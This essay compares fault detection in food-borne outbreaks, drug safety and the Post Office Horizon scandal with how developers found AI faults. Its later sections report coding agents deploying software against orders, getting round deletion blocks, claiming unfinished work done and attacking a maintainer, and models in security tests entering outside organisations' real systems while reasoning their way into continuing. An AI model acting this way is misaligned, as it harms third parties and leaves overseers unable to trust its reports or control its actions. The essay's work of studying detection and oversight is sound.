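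Public health laboratories connect such cases by comparing the bacteria. A hospital grows a sample, called an isolate, from the patient's blood and sends it to a laboratory, which reads its whole genome, about three million letters of DNA. Copying errors build up slowly in bacterial DNA, so two isolates that differ by only a few letters probably have a recent common ancestor, perhaps in one slicing machine. The laboratory looks for close matches among isolates from other patients, from food and from places where people make or serve it. A match between two patients does not show which food they shared, so investigators then ask the patients what they ate and trace the products back.

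US laboratories had been pooling cruder DNA fingerprints since 1998. They cut the DNA with an enzyme and sorted the pieces by size with an electric field, which produced a pattern of bands. Distantly related strains could have the same pattern. If a country has 800 cases a year, divided evenly among 100 patterns, each pattern turns up about eight times a year, give or take three, so three extra cases from a contaminated cheese would not stand out. But if unrelated cases almost never have matching genomes, three that match are conspicuous. Investigators using genomes can therefore look for two or three matching cases instead of comparing rates, which may need thousands of cases.

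In September 2013, several US agencies began sequencing all the *Listeria* isolates that laboratories obtained from patients, food and the environment, and posting the results in a public database. Investigators solved two outbreaks in the year before the project, five in its first year and nine in its second. They also detected more clusters of related cases after it began.

This is the closest any of these fields comes to a before-and-after measurement, but the numbers are small. If each of the 11 solved outbreaks had been equally likely to fall in the year before the project or in its second year, there would have been about a 3% chance of two or fewer falling in the earlier year. The agencies also relied on interviews and product tracing, so sequencing can't explain the whole increase. And the laboratories had already been pooling band patterns for 15 years, so the comparison shows the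 benefit of adding more detailed fingerprints to an existing pool, not the benefit of pooling separate records.

European research comes closer to measuring the value of a larger pool. Van Walle, Björkman and colleagues (2018), in *Retrospective validation of whole genome sequencing-enhanced surveillance of listeriosis in Europe*, analysed 2,726 isolates taken from patients in 27 countries between 2010 and 2015. About half of the cases belonged to clusters, and around a third of those were in clusters that crossed a border, often lasting several years, according to Infection Control Today's *Listeria surveillance new EU wide study reveals most outbreaks remain undetected*. Yet EU countries reported only five listeriosis outbreaks in 2015 and two in 2016, so they probably missed many.

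The researchers concluded that sequencing at EU level could detect clusters up to five months sooner than investigations within single countries. This gives some indication of how much the detection lag could shrink, although five months is the upper end of an estimate based on old samples, and it combines the benefits of sequencing and of pooling across borders.

Many of these clusters developed slowly. Austrian law requires every laboratory to forward its *Listeria* isolates to a national centre. *Whole Genome Sequencing Based Surveillance of L. monocytogenes* (Pietzka, Allerberger and colleagues, 2019) describes seven patients there whose isolates had a band pattern new to the country. Two of the isolates dated from January 2016, and the other five from the following 20 months. *Whole-Genome Sequencing Detection of Ongoing Listeria Contamination at a Restaurant* (Barkley, Gosciminski and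 Miller, 2016) traces three Rhode Island cases from 2014 to one likely source, a restaurant, and links the restaurant to a case from the year before.

A US outbreak from ice cream lasted even longer, from 2010 to 2015, before investigators had connected all its cases to two of the producer's factories. The review *Metagenomics* notes that guidelines for listeriosis generally set a 120-day window for finding related cases, compared with 16 days for other food-borne infections. A developer that deletes its API logs after 30 days could not use them to connect cases months or years apart.

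European authorities have since made more of this routine. *The European Union One Health 2024 Zoonoses Report* describes a shared system, launched in 2022, that combines genomes from patients, food, animals and the environment. According to the report, sequencing has found clusters among cases that would otherwise look unconnected.

A model's bad outputs contain nothing like a bacterial genome that investigators could use to trace them to a common source. If two summaries each misstate a figure, the cause may be one flaw or two unrelated errors, and the text alone will seldom show which. Bacteria from the same cheese also stay nearly identical whoever eats them, whereas the leap-year fault in the earlier example looked different in each product. The closest substitute for a genome is probably a label that software attaches to each reply, recording the exact version of the model, the servers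 that produced the reply and the time. Investigators could not prove a common cause from such a label, but they could use it to identify which complaints could have one. Unlike laboratories, which cannot rerun an infection, developers can also send a suspect request to the model a thousand more times.

Deployers have no duty comparable to Austria's requirement to forward every isolate. The agencies that keep the *Listeria* databases are also independent of the companies that sell the food. They succeed when they find an outbreak, while a developer that pooled records of its model's faults would be gathering evidence against its own product.

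### Drug side effects and the cases nobody reports

Medicine has had large pooled records of suspected harm for decades, but most cases never enter them. A drug trial may involve only a few thousand patients, too few to reveal a rare side effect, so regulators also rely on evidence from everyday use. A doctor who suspects that a drug has harmed a patient can report it to the regulator or the manufacturer. In the European Union, such reports go into EudraVigilance, a database that the European Medicines Agency runs.

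The database does not record how many patients took a drug and stayed well. A developer's inbox for bug reports has the same gap, and drug regulators have a partial remedy that developers could copy, which is to compare reports with other reports. Suppose a database holds 400 reports about a new drug, of which 20 mention liver damage, and 100,000 reports about all other drugs, of which 1,000 mention it. The proportional reporting ratio is

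(20/400) / (1,000/100,000) = 5,

so liver damage makes up five times as large a share of the new drug's reports. Somebody should then investigate. If doctors report the same fraction of every kind of harm for every drug, that fraction cancels out of the ratio, and under-reporting only delays the evidence.

The delay can be long because most side effects go unreported. Hazell and Shakir's review, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), combined 37 studies from 12 countries. In each, researchers searched intensively for side effects in a group of patients and compared their findings with the voluntary reports. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. If people report 6% of cases, it takes about 50 cases on average to produce three reports.

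Serious side effects were not consistently reported more often than others. In five studies of general practice, a median of 95% of all side effects went unreported, compared with 80% of the more serious ones. But in five hospital studies, the median for more serious side effects was also 95%.

Even a conspicuous drug reaction may go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening condition, usually caused by a drug, in which large areas of skin come away. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study that counted 674 episodes over six years. Only 4% of them, or about 27, had been reported to the national programme. The rate can be much higher. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of cases among 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Even 27 reports might be enough to identify a dangerous drug if most of them involved the same one.

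More recent evidence comes from Switzerland, where health professionals must by law report serious or previously unknown drug reactions. *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations* (Weber, Bartel and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which health professionals had reported only 3% to 12% of hospital admissions caused by drug reactions. Weber and colleagues then looked for the missing cases by searching the diagnosis codes that four hospitals already recorded for every admission. They read 814 patient records found this way and stopped, as planned, once they had confirmed 200 cases.

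The same hospitals had been sending the regulator about 18 reports a year. Weber and colleagues estimate that the hospitals have roughly 500 such admissions a year. Even if all 18 reports were about these admissions, staff had been reporting fewer than 4% of them. Checking a record took a median of one minute, and preparing and sending a confirmed case took eight. If those times were typical, 200 reports took about 40 hours of work in all.

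Switzerland's experience suggests that a legal duty to report is not enough to fill a pooled record. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review by the same team, which found a strong relationship between under-reporting and professionals' knowledge and attitudes. The Swiss researchers avoided this problem by using information that hospital staff had to record anyway. But their method depended on doctors having already diagnosed a drug reaction, so it recovered cases that someone had recognised and not reported, but could not find those that everyone had attributed to something else.

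A pooled record can also change because different people have started to report. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, the growth in EudraVigilance seems to come mainly from reports of non-serious reactions by people outside the health professions, after changes in the law took effect in 2012. The article also states that the extent of under-reporting is unknown and may differ between drugs. If it does differ, the ratio in the earlier example is unreliable. For example, if newspapers run stories about liver damage from one drug, patients who take it may report liver trouble that patients on other drugs would not mention.

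A deployer's support staff are in much the same position as busy doctors. Most wrong answers, like most cases of nausea, could have an ordinary cause, and the person who notices one gains little by reporting it. Doctors at least have medical training, usually know which drugs the patient took, and have an established place to send a report, while many support staff have no equivalent. If doctors who are legally required to report serious cases report only 3% to 12% of them, deployers with no such duty may well report a smaller share, although nobody has measured it.

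Drug regulators also want the reports and can restrict a drug or take it off the market. No public body does this for ordinary errors in AI models. But the Swiss researchers' approach could work without one. AI products routinely produce logs, and a deployer or developer could search them, as far as privacy terms allow, instead of waiting for complaints.

### The Post Office and the people told they were alone

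Public health agencies and drug regulators want to find faults, but the British Post Office insisted for years that there were none.

From 1999 the state-owned Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in thousands of branches. Self-employed managers called subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. At the end of each accounting period, a subpostmaster compared the cash and stock in the branch with the totals in Horizon. If a fault had made those totals too high, the branch appeared to have lost money. In one fault, the screen froze while someone was recording a delivery of cash, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the same delivery again. The branch then seemed to be missing thousands of pounds that it had never received.

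A shortfall also appears when a clerk gives too much change or steals. A subpostmaster could not tell from the final figure which had happened, and had no access to the software or to other branches' accounts. Many rang the Post Office's helpline or told its investigators that they suspected the computer. They later testified that staff repeatedly told them nobody else was having this problem.

That answer kept subpostmasters from learning that other branches had made the same complaint, which would have been their best evidence. Some made up the difference from their savings, and others pleaded guilty to false accounting, hoping to avoid a theft charge. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

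The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that about 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015. According to the newspaper, the first part of the public inquiry's report concluded that the Post Office's bosses should have known the Horizon system was faulty, yet maintained that it was accurate. It also found a real possibility that 13 people had taken their own lives because of what happened to them. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes ordeals ranging from liability for small sums to wrongful imprisonment.

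That first volume covered the human cost and compensation. Sir Wyn Williams, the inquiry's chair, explained in his July 2026 *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he had wanted to put those who suffered first. The rest of his report was still unpublished at the time.

People outside the Post Office connected the cases. In 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters who blamed Horizon for their losses. That year Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales after disputing its shortfalls, founded the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, and more people came forward as they learned that others had the same problem. A group of 555 claimants, led by Bates, took the Post Office to court. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs, errors and defects that could cause shortfalls in branch accounts.

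The detection lag was about ten years if measured to a magazine's publication of the pattern, and about 20 if measured to the court's ruling. A lack of reports caused hardly any of that delay. Subpostmasters saw the shortfalls, often suspected the software correctly and told the Post Office. The Post Office had records from every branch, but it treated each shortfall as a local matter. Like the people in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment, it had already formed a view, but it had a much stronger reason to keep that view because it had won convictions. Seven interviews by journalists did more to reveal the pattern than the whole central record because somebody compared them with an open mind.

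AI deployers are much better placed than subpostmasters were. Most are companies, they can often switch to another model, and no developer prosecutes its customers for a model's mistakes. They can search the internet for similar complaints within minutes. Developers compete for customers, so they have a commercial reason to repair faults. They may also accept evidence of a fault more readily than the Post Office did, because admitting it would not overturn a thousand convictions.

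The evidence is similar, though. A misstated figure, like a shortfall, could easily have a local cause, and the company that sees the most cases also supplied the suspect system. If a developer's support staff tell a hundred deployers to check their own prompts, each may conclude that it alone has the problem. The staff could make this less likely by also telling each deployer how many others had reported something similar that month.

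## AI faults that users noticed first

Unlike the Post Office, AI developers have sometimes published detailed accounts of their own faults. Several faults in 2025 and 2026 came to light after users had complained for days or weeks, and the accounts give enough dates to estimate the detection lag. Most of those who complained were using the developer's own chatbot or coding tool. Only a few cases involve deployers, the organisations that matter most to the small-slice argument.

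### Flattery in GPT-4o

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, two or three days after the release, OpenAI could tell from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

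The fault was in the model itself, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it got through testing. The results of the company's automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with other people's. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none named flattery, and OpenAI did not test for it before release. The company trusted the users' approval over the testers' unease.

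That trial could hardly have caught this fault, because many people enjoy flattery and rate it well. A larger trial with the same questions would have produced the same mistaken result with more confidence. OpenAI believes that user ratings also helped cause the problem. When training this version, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which probably weakened the reward that had been keeping flattery in check.

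Wide release increased the number of people who objected. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which thanks those who spoke up. In terms of numbers, this supports the many-eyes argument. But all those people were using one product, and the company that received their complaints had also trained the model and knew about the change it had made three days earlier. A deployer's customers would have complained to the deployer, which might not have known about an update.

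### Three serving faults in Claude

In August 2025 some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Began | What went wrong in replies | Models | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long texts | August 5 | Lower quality | Sonnet 4 | September 4 |
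| Wrong configuration on servers using Google's TPU chips | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in English text, broken code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| Compiler bug in the step that picks the next token | August 25–26 | The likeliest token sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, perhaps some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 for Haiku, September 12 for Opus |

At first the misrouting affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, and Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the early complaints from normal variation in feedback. On August 29, a routine change to how engineers spread work between servers accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and complaints jumped that day. The fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, two days later. Anthropic had begun to investigate in late August because complaints had become more frequent and persistent,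 but it did not immediately connect the jump with the change.

Anthropic did not publish an error rate for misrouted replies. Suppose they were wrong 12% of the time and other replies 2%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall error rate would rise from 2% to 2.08%, and by the formula used earlier a deployer would need to check about 192,000 outputs to detect the rise. With 16% misrouted, the rate would be 3.6%, and the deployer would need to check only about 590. This difference would help explain why the fault went unrecognised for more than three weeks and then produced a wave of complaints within about a day.

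The fault also affected users very unevenly. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Their follow-up messages were then likely to go there too, so a minority had repeated problems while others saw nothing unusual. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud. Two deployers of the same model could have compared results, found that only one had a problem, and reasonably concluded that the model was sound.

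InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the postmortem, which described the reports as a confusing mix that "didn't point to any single cause." There were three causes, so any single explanation would have contradicted many of the complaints.

Anthropic had far more data than any deployer but had trouble using it. Its tests did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the bad replies they needed. The compiler bug was particularly hard to find because it came and went with unrelated details, such as whether a debugging tool was running, and the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. A workaround that engineers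 had added in December 2024 for a different problem hid the bug until they removed it.

User reports filled some of these gaps. Anthropic first saw the compiler bug's effects in Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on September 4. It then noticed that users' complaints about Opus 3, an older model, fitted the same bug, and undid the change there on September 12. In this case Anthropic did perform the fifth step of detection, connecting reports about different models, although it already knew from Haiku 3.5 what to look for.

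The faults affected outside deployers as well as Anthropic's own products. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log of the incident on its status page, lists the API alongside the Claude app and Claude Code. On September 9, Anthropic wrote in the log that detailed community reports had helped it identify and isolate the bugs. The log doesn't include the number of reports that came from companies building on the API, so we can't tell whether deployers noticed the bugs before or after individual users.

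### Complaints about coding tools

OpenAI had a similar experience that autumn with Codex, its programming tool. Complaints grew in the weeks around September 15, 2025, when OpenAI launched a new Codex model. The company's own use of Codex and its main statistics showed no immediate sign of trouble, but it assigned engineers to investigate full time and announced a plan on October 24. The engineers moved OpenAI's staff to the same set-up as customers and improved the feedback command so that they could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the reply. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

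On October 31, Tibo (2025) reported for the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that they had found several small causes rather than a single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the tool lost accuracy when it repeatedly summarised long conversations to save space. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in the code that constrains the form of replies made the model switch languages mid-sentence. Claude had shown nearly the same symptom two months earlier for an unrelated reason, so matching reports by symptom can also group faults with different causes.

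The investigation missed at least one fault. A version of Codex released on October 1 removed certain settings that tell programs where to find their supporting libraries. Most users were unaffected, but on some scientific and graphics-processing set-ups, programs silently fell back on much slower methods. In one benchmark, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user called johnzfitch, describes how he traced a group of reports about missing settings to the change that caused them. He published his diagnosis on January 8, 2026 (99 days after the release), and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

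Of these cases, this one most resembles Raymond's account of Linux. The fault was in the program around the model, and that program's source code and bug reports are public. Johnzfitch could not have traced a fault inside the model this way.

Anthropic's next long dispute with its users was about Claude Code. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints of March and April 2026 to three changes.

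- **March 4.** Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses had made it seem frozen. Users soon said that it felt less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
- **March 26.** Engineers tried to save money and time by deleting Claude's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Through a bug, the tool went on deleting it at every turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. They fixed the bug on April 10.
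- **April 16.** A new instruction told Claude to keep its text between actions to 25 words and most final replies to 100. It made the code worse, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

The changes reached different groups of users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began to look into complaints in early March and again struggled to distinguish them from ordinary grumbling. At first, neither its tests nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments had made the memory bug harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Weeks of testing before the release of the April 16 instruction had found no harm. Anthropic then ran a wider set of tests with individual lines of the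 instructions removed, and one of these tests showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples ultimately allowed it to find and fix the faults. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Muratcan Koylan of Sully.ai wrote that the experience made people question the quality of their own work. The head of the security firm TrustedSec said that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code by tracking defects, security problems and completed tasks. Few customers would have had similar measurements with which to challenge the company's denials.

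All three faults were in the product around the model. Companies that called the same models through the API were unaffected, so the case is only an analogy to dispersed deployment, although the changes did reach the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents that outside companies can use. The case favours the small-slice argument, because three partial faults were enough to confuse a developer that controlled the product, knew every change it had made and heard from users directly.

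### Deployers that noticed first

The clearest case of deployers noticing a change before the developer explained it began in May 2025. Google had been offering a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro under a name ending in its date, 03-25. When Google released a newer version, 05-06, it redirected requests for the old version to the new one without telling the companies that had built on it.

Some users noticed faults because their own products stopped working properly. In H_Express's forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one company reported that its internal tests were now consistently failing in many cases, with slower responses and more invented facts. A developer of software for comparing legal texts wrote that things were broken. Another customer, who was getting replies cut short, wrote that he had spent hours looking for the error in his own code and had assumed he was the only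 one affected.

His assumption is an example of the small-slice argument, but he was able to correct it because each reply from Google's API included the exact version of the model that had produced it. He had asked for 03-25, but the replies he received were labeled 05-06. Other participants fixed the settings that control randomness, sent the same requests to differently named versions on Google's cloud service, and compared the text, its length and the token probabilities. The results showed that the original model was still available there.

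Deployers built their own small shared record in the thread, which also reached companies with other complaints. The maker of an app for trauma survivors had reported in a separate thread, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, that an update stopped the app from handling sensitive material. A reply there blamed the redirection and invited him to join the main thread. Techzine reported that Google had confirmed it knew of his complaint but had not yet explained it. Google responded formally to the main thread eight days after it began. In June, a Google product manager said that the next version closed the gap on "03-25 regressions," according to the press report *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

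Google had switched the models on purpose, so only the loss of quality was a flaw. The switch was also unusually easy to trace, because it affected every request for the old version through that API and changed the version label on every reply. These companies would have had much less evidence of a fault that affected 0.8% of requests and left the label unchanged.

In a second case, users reported the fault to a single large deployer. Cursor, a coding tool, let its customers choose among models from several companies. In *Gemini 2.5 Issues*, a thread on its forum, customers complained of looping, poor answers and replies in the wrong language. One found that every model except Gemini worked, but still asked whether the problem was his. Cursor gave Google some of the failing cases, which Google used to find and fix the fault.

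Cursor could gather complaints from many customers, and those customers could run a different model in the same product, which ruled out most explanations other than the model. A shop with one chatbot on one model could not gather complaints from that many customers or compare models.

### Oddities that seemed harmless

A fault that is obvious to everyone who sees it can still take a long time to get attention. In June 2025 a user posted a screenshot in which Gemini wrote that it was a fool and that nobody could trust it any longer, and deleted the code it had produced. In one of the similar posts that followed, the model repeated "I am a disgrace" more than 80 times in a row. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) reported that on August 7 Google's Logan Kilpatrick called the behavior "an annoying infinite looping bug" that the company was working to fix.

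At least five weeks passed between the first of these posts and that acknowledgement. Google may have understood the problem sooner, since a spokesperson told Ars Technica the next day that the company had already released partial fixes (*Google Gemini struggles to write code*). The spokesperson said the problem affected less than 1% of traffic. The post Kilpatrick replied to came from an account that publishes memes, so people may have shared the evidence partly because it was funny.

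*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces a subtler habit that OpenAI's models developed, that of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI began checking the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. They found that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not investigate further at that point.

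In March 2026, after the release of GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed many more of these creatures. This time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in replies to people who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That setting accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often as in other replies. While training the model for this personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given extra reward to metaphors about creatures, and the habit had spread to replies outside it. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone found the cause, so it picked up the habit too.

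This flaw in the model itself was statistical, so a single answer mentioning a goblin couldn't establish it. Users helped by complaining about the tone, but none of them could have measured a 175% rise in the word "goblin" from their own conversations. OpenAI could count the word across all of ChatGPT, and it still took about four months to get from the first count to the first clue about the cause.

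### Collecting what users post

Users post so many examples of AI misbehaviour that researchers can compile a record without help from developers or deployers. For *Scheming in the wild*, a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for signs of scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what the developer or user intends. They also included related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

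The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded the obviously irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. It gave 895 posts at least 5 points. After merging posts about the same event, they had 698 incidents.

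Two experts rated 52 posts by hand to check the scoring. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their combined judgement at 0.77.

Most of the harm was minor or easy to undo, but some patterns recurred. Some coding assistants put software into live use after users had forbidden it, while others got around a block on deleting files or claimed to have finished work they had not done. A user who saw one of these cases could easily have mistaken it for a freak accident. The highest-scoring incident, at 8 points, involved an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

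The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so increased posting on X does not explain the whole increase. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that people may have begun to use agents more, or to post better evidence. Like drug regulators, they also don't know how many uses caused no trouble.

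The researchers used posts because they are available within minutes, while incident databases can take weeks or months to add a case. But posts are hard to verify, since a user can fake a screenshot or leave out the instruction that provoked a reply. The method also favours conspicuous flaws, because users are unlikely to post a screenshot of a summary with one wrong figure. The researchers found no clear cases in which a model's stated reasoning differed from its real reasoning, and they suggest that people outside a laboratory may not notice such cases.

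### How long recognition took

Developers do not always say when they identified a fault, so some of the lags below are measured to the date of the fix and may be a few days too long. The table omits Google's redirection of Gemini and Anthropic's change to reasoning effort because the companies made those changes deliberately.

| Fault | Kind of flaw | Where it lay | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
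| GPT-4o's flattery | Conspicuous in the worst replies | Model | 2–3 days |
| Claude Code's word limits | Statistical | Product | 4 days |
| Stray characters in Claude | Conspicuous | Serving systems | 8 days |
| Compiler bug, Claude Haiku 3.5 | Statistical | Serving systems | 9–10 days |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | Rare, only after an idle hour | Product | 15 days |
| Compiler bug, Claude Opus 3 | Statistical | Serving systems | 17–18 days |
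| Misrouted Claude requests | Statistical | Serving systems | 30 days |
| Gemini's self-criticism | Conspicuous | Not disclosed | Up to 5 weeks or more |
| Codex's missing settings | Rare, only on some set-ups | Product | 99 days |
| Goblins in ChatGPT | Statistical | Model | About 4 months to the first clue |

Conspicuous flaws tended to have shorter lags, as the probability models predict, with exceptions in both directions. Anthropic found the effect of its word limits in four days because it was already investigating complaints and happened to test the line that set those limits. OpenAI saw the rise in goblins early but did not think it mattered. The share of affected traffic seems to have mattered at least as much as the kind of flaw. GPT-4o's flattery reached ChatGPT's users within two days, while Claude's misrouting at first affected fewer than 1% of requests.

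Ten faults are too few to separate these influences, and they are not a representative sample. The table leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, including any that disappeared when the developer replaced the model, so the lags look shorter than they are. Suppose that 100 faults begin at a steady rate over one year, and that half take a month to recognise and the other half take three years. At the end of the year, a researcher could list about 46 faults, all with a lag of one month, although the true average would be 18.5 months.

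The faults that companies explain publicly are an even narrower selection. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 postmortem, published after weeks of public complaint, that it does not normally share so much technical detail about its systems. Many of those complaints came from programmers, who can run a model's code to see whether it works, use the tools for hours a day, and are used to filing bug reports. A patient who reads a slightly worse summary of a medical letter has none of these advantages, so a fault confined to such summaries could last much longer and never lead to a postmortem.

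## AI faults found by searching central logs

Developers can also search their own logs for faults without waiting for complaints. Anthropic did this on a large scale in the summer of 2026, and its accounts are the best public evidence of what a developer can learn from pooled logs. The logs came from tests and internal use, not customers' products, so the findings apply only indirectly to deployers.

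### A search that another company prompted

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. It regularly tests how well Claude can attack computer systems, in exercises that are supposed to be cut off from the internet. Each run leaves a transcript of what the model read, wrote and did.

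Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By July 24, the second day of the review, staff had found three incidents in which a model had entered an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest dated from April. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet connection, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

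The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. Even an organisation that had spotted an intruder would have had little reason to suspect an AI model in a test, and no way to know of the other two cases. Anthropic could find all three within a day because the transcripts were in one place.

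However, those transcripts had contained the evidence for up to three months. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in the company's answers to him suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is hard to prove, but Anthropic started searching only after it learned what to look for from a rival's disclosure. OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance. According to Casar, OpenAI acknowledged in its report that an internal team saw the models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated the matter.

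Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company's monitoring had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. The company watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling is much more likely to catch common faults than rare ones. Anthropic eventually identified seven runs in which a model had entered outside systems. A sample of one transcript in a hundred would have had a 7% chance of including at least one of those runs, and a sample of one in ten would have had a 52% chance. The reviewer would still have had to recognise what the transcript showed.

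### What the first search missed

The seventh run came to light in August. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, but the agent missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed this while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and had agreed to investigate. The set included an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had gone undetected for about seven months. On September 2, a week before Anthropic disclosed that incident, Casar was still asking whether the company could confirm that the first three incidents were the only ones.

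Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with security. Software first picked out the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) wrongly reported that the scan was needed to find the four incidents.

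The first stage matters because it reduces the number of false alarms staff have to read. If Claude wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 10,000, reviewing 9.2 million transcripts would produce about 920 false alarms along with the seven real cases. Reviewing all 481 million would produce about 48,100 false alarms.

But software can do this kind of screening only if the fault leaves a mark it can recognise. A web address in a supposedly closed test is such a mark, as a matching genome is for *Listeria*. A summary that misstates a figure leaves no such mark, so someone would have to compare each summary with the original document, and the first stage would save no work.

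The search also depended on Anthropic having kept old transcripts, including that of the January case, which it found in August. Under its usual 30-day retention limit, a search of ordinary API traffic on July 24 would have reached back only to late June.

### Deciding whether the model was at fault

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed after it found the transcripts. On July 30 it judged them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. The models had mostly written that they were in a simulation, and the company largely accepted that they believed this. By August 31 it had also identified two faults in the models, and on September 9 it published a longer assessment. One fault was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could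 cause harm.

Anthropic could test these explanations because it had both the transcripts and the models. Researchers changed the evidence in Claude Mythos 5's transcript and restarted the model from chosen points. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that a system was real.

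In another incident, an unreleased research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. But when the researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it carried on in most of the runs, so reading the original transcript alone would have given too favourable a view. An outside organisation with one damaged system would not have had even that transcript.

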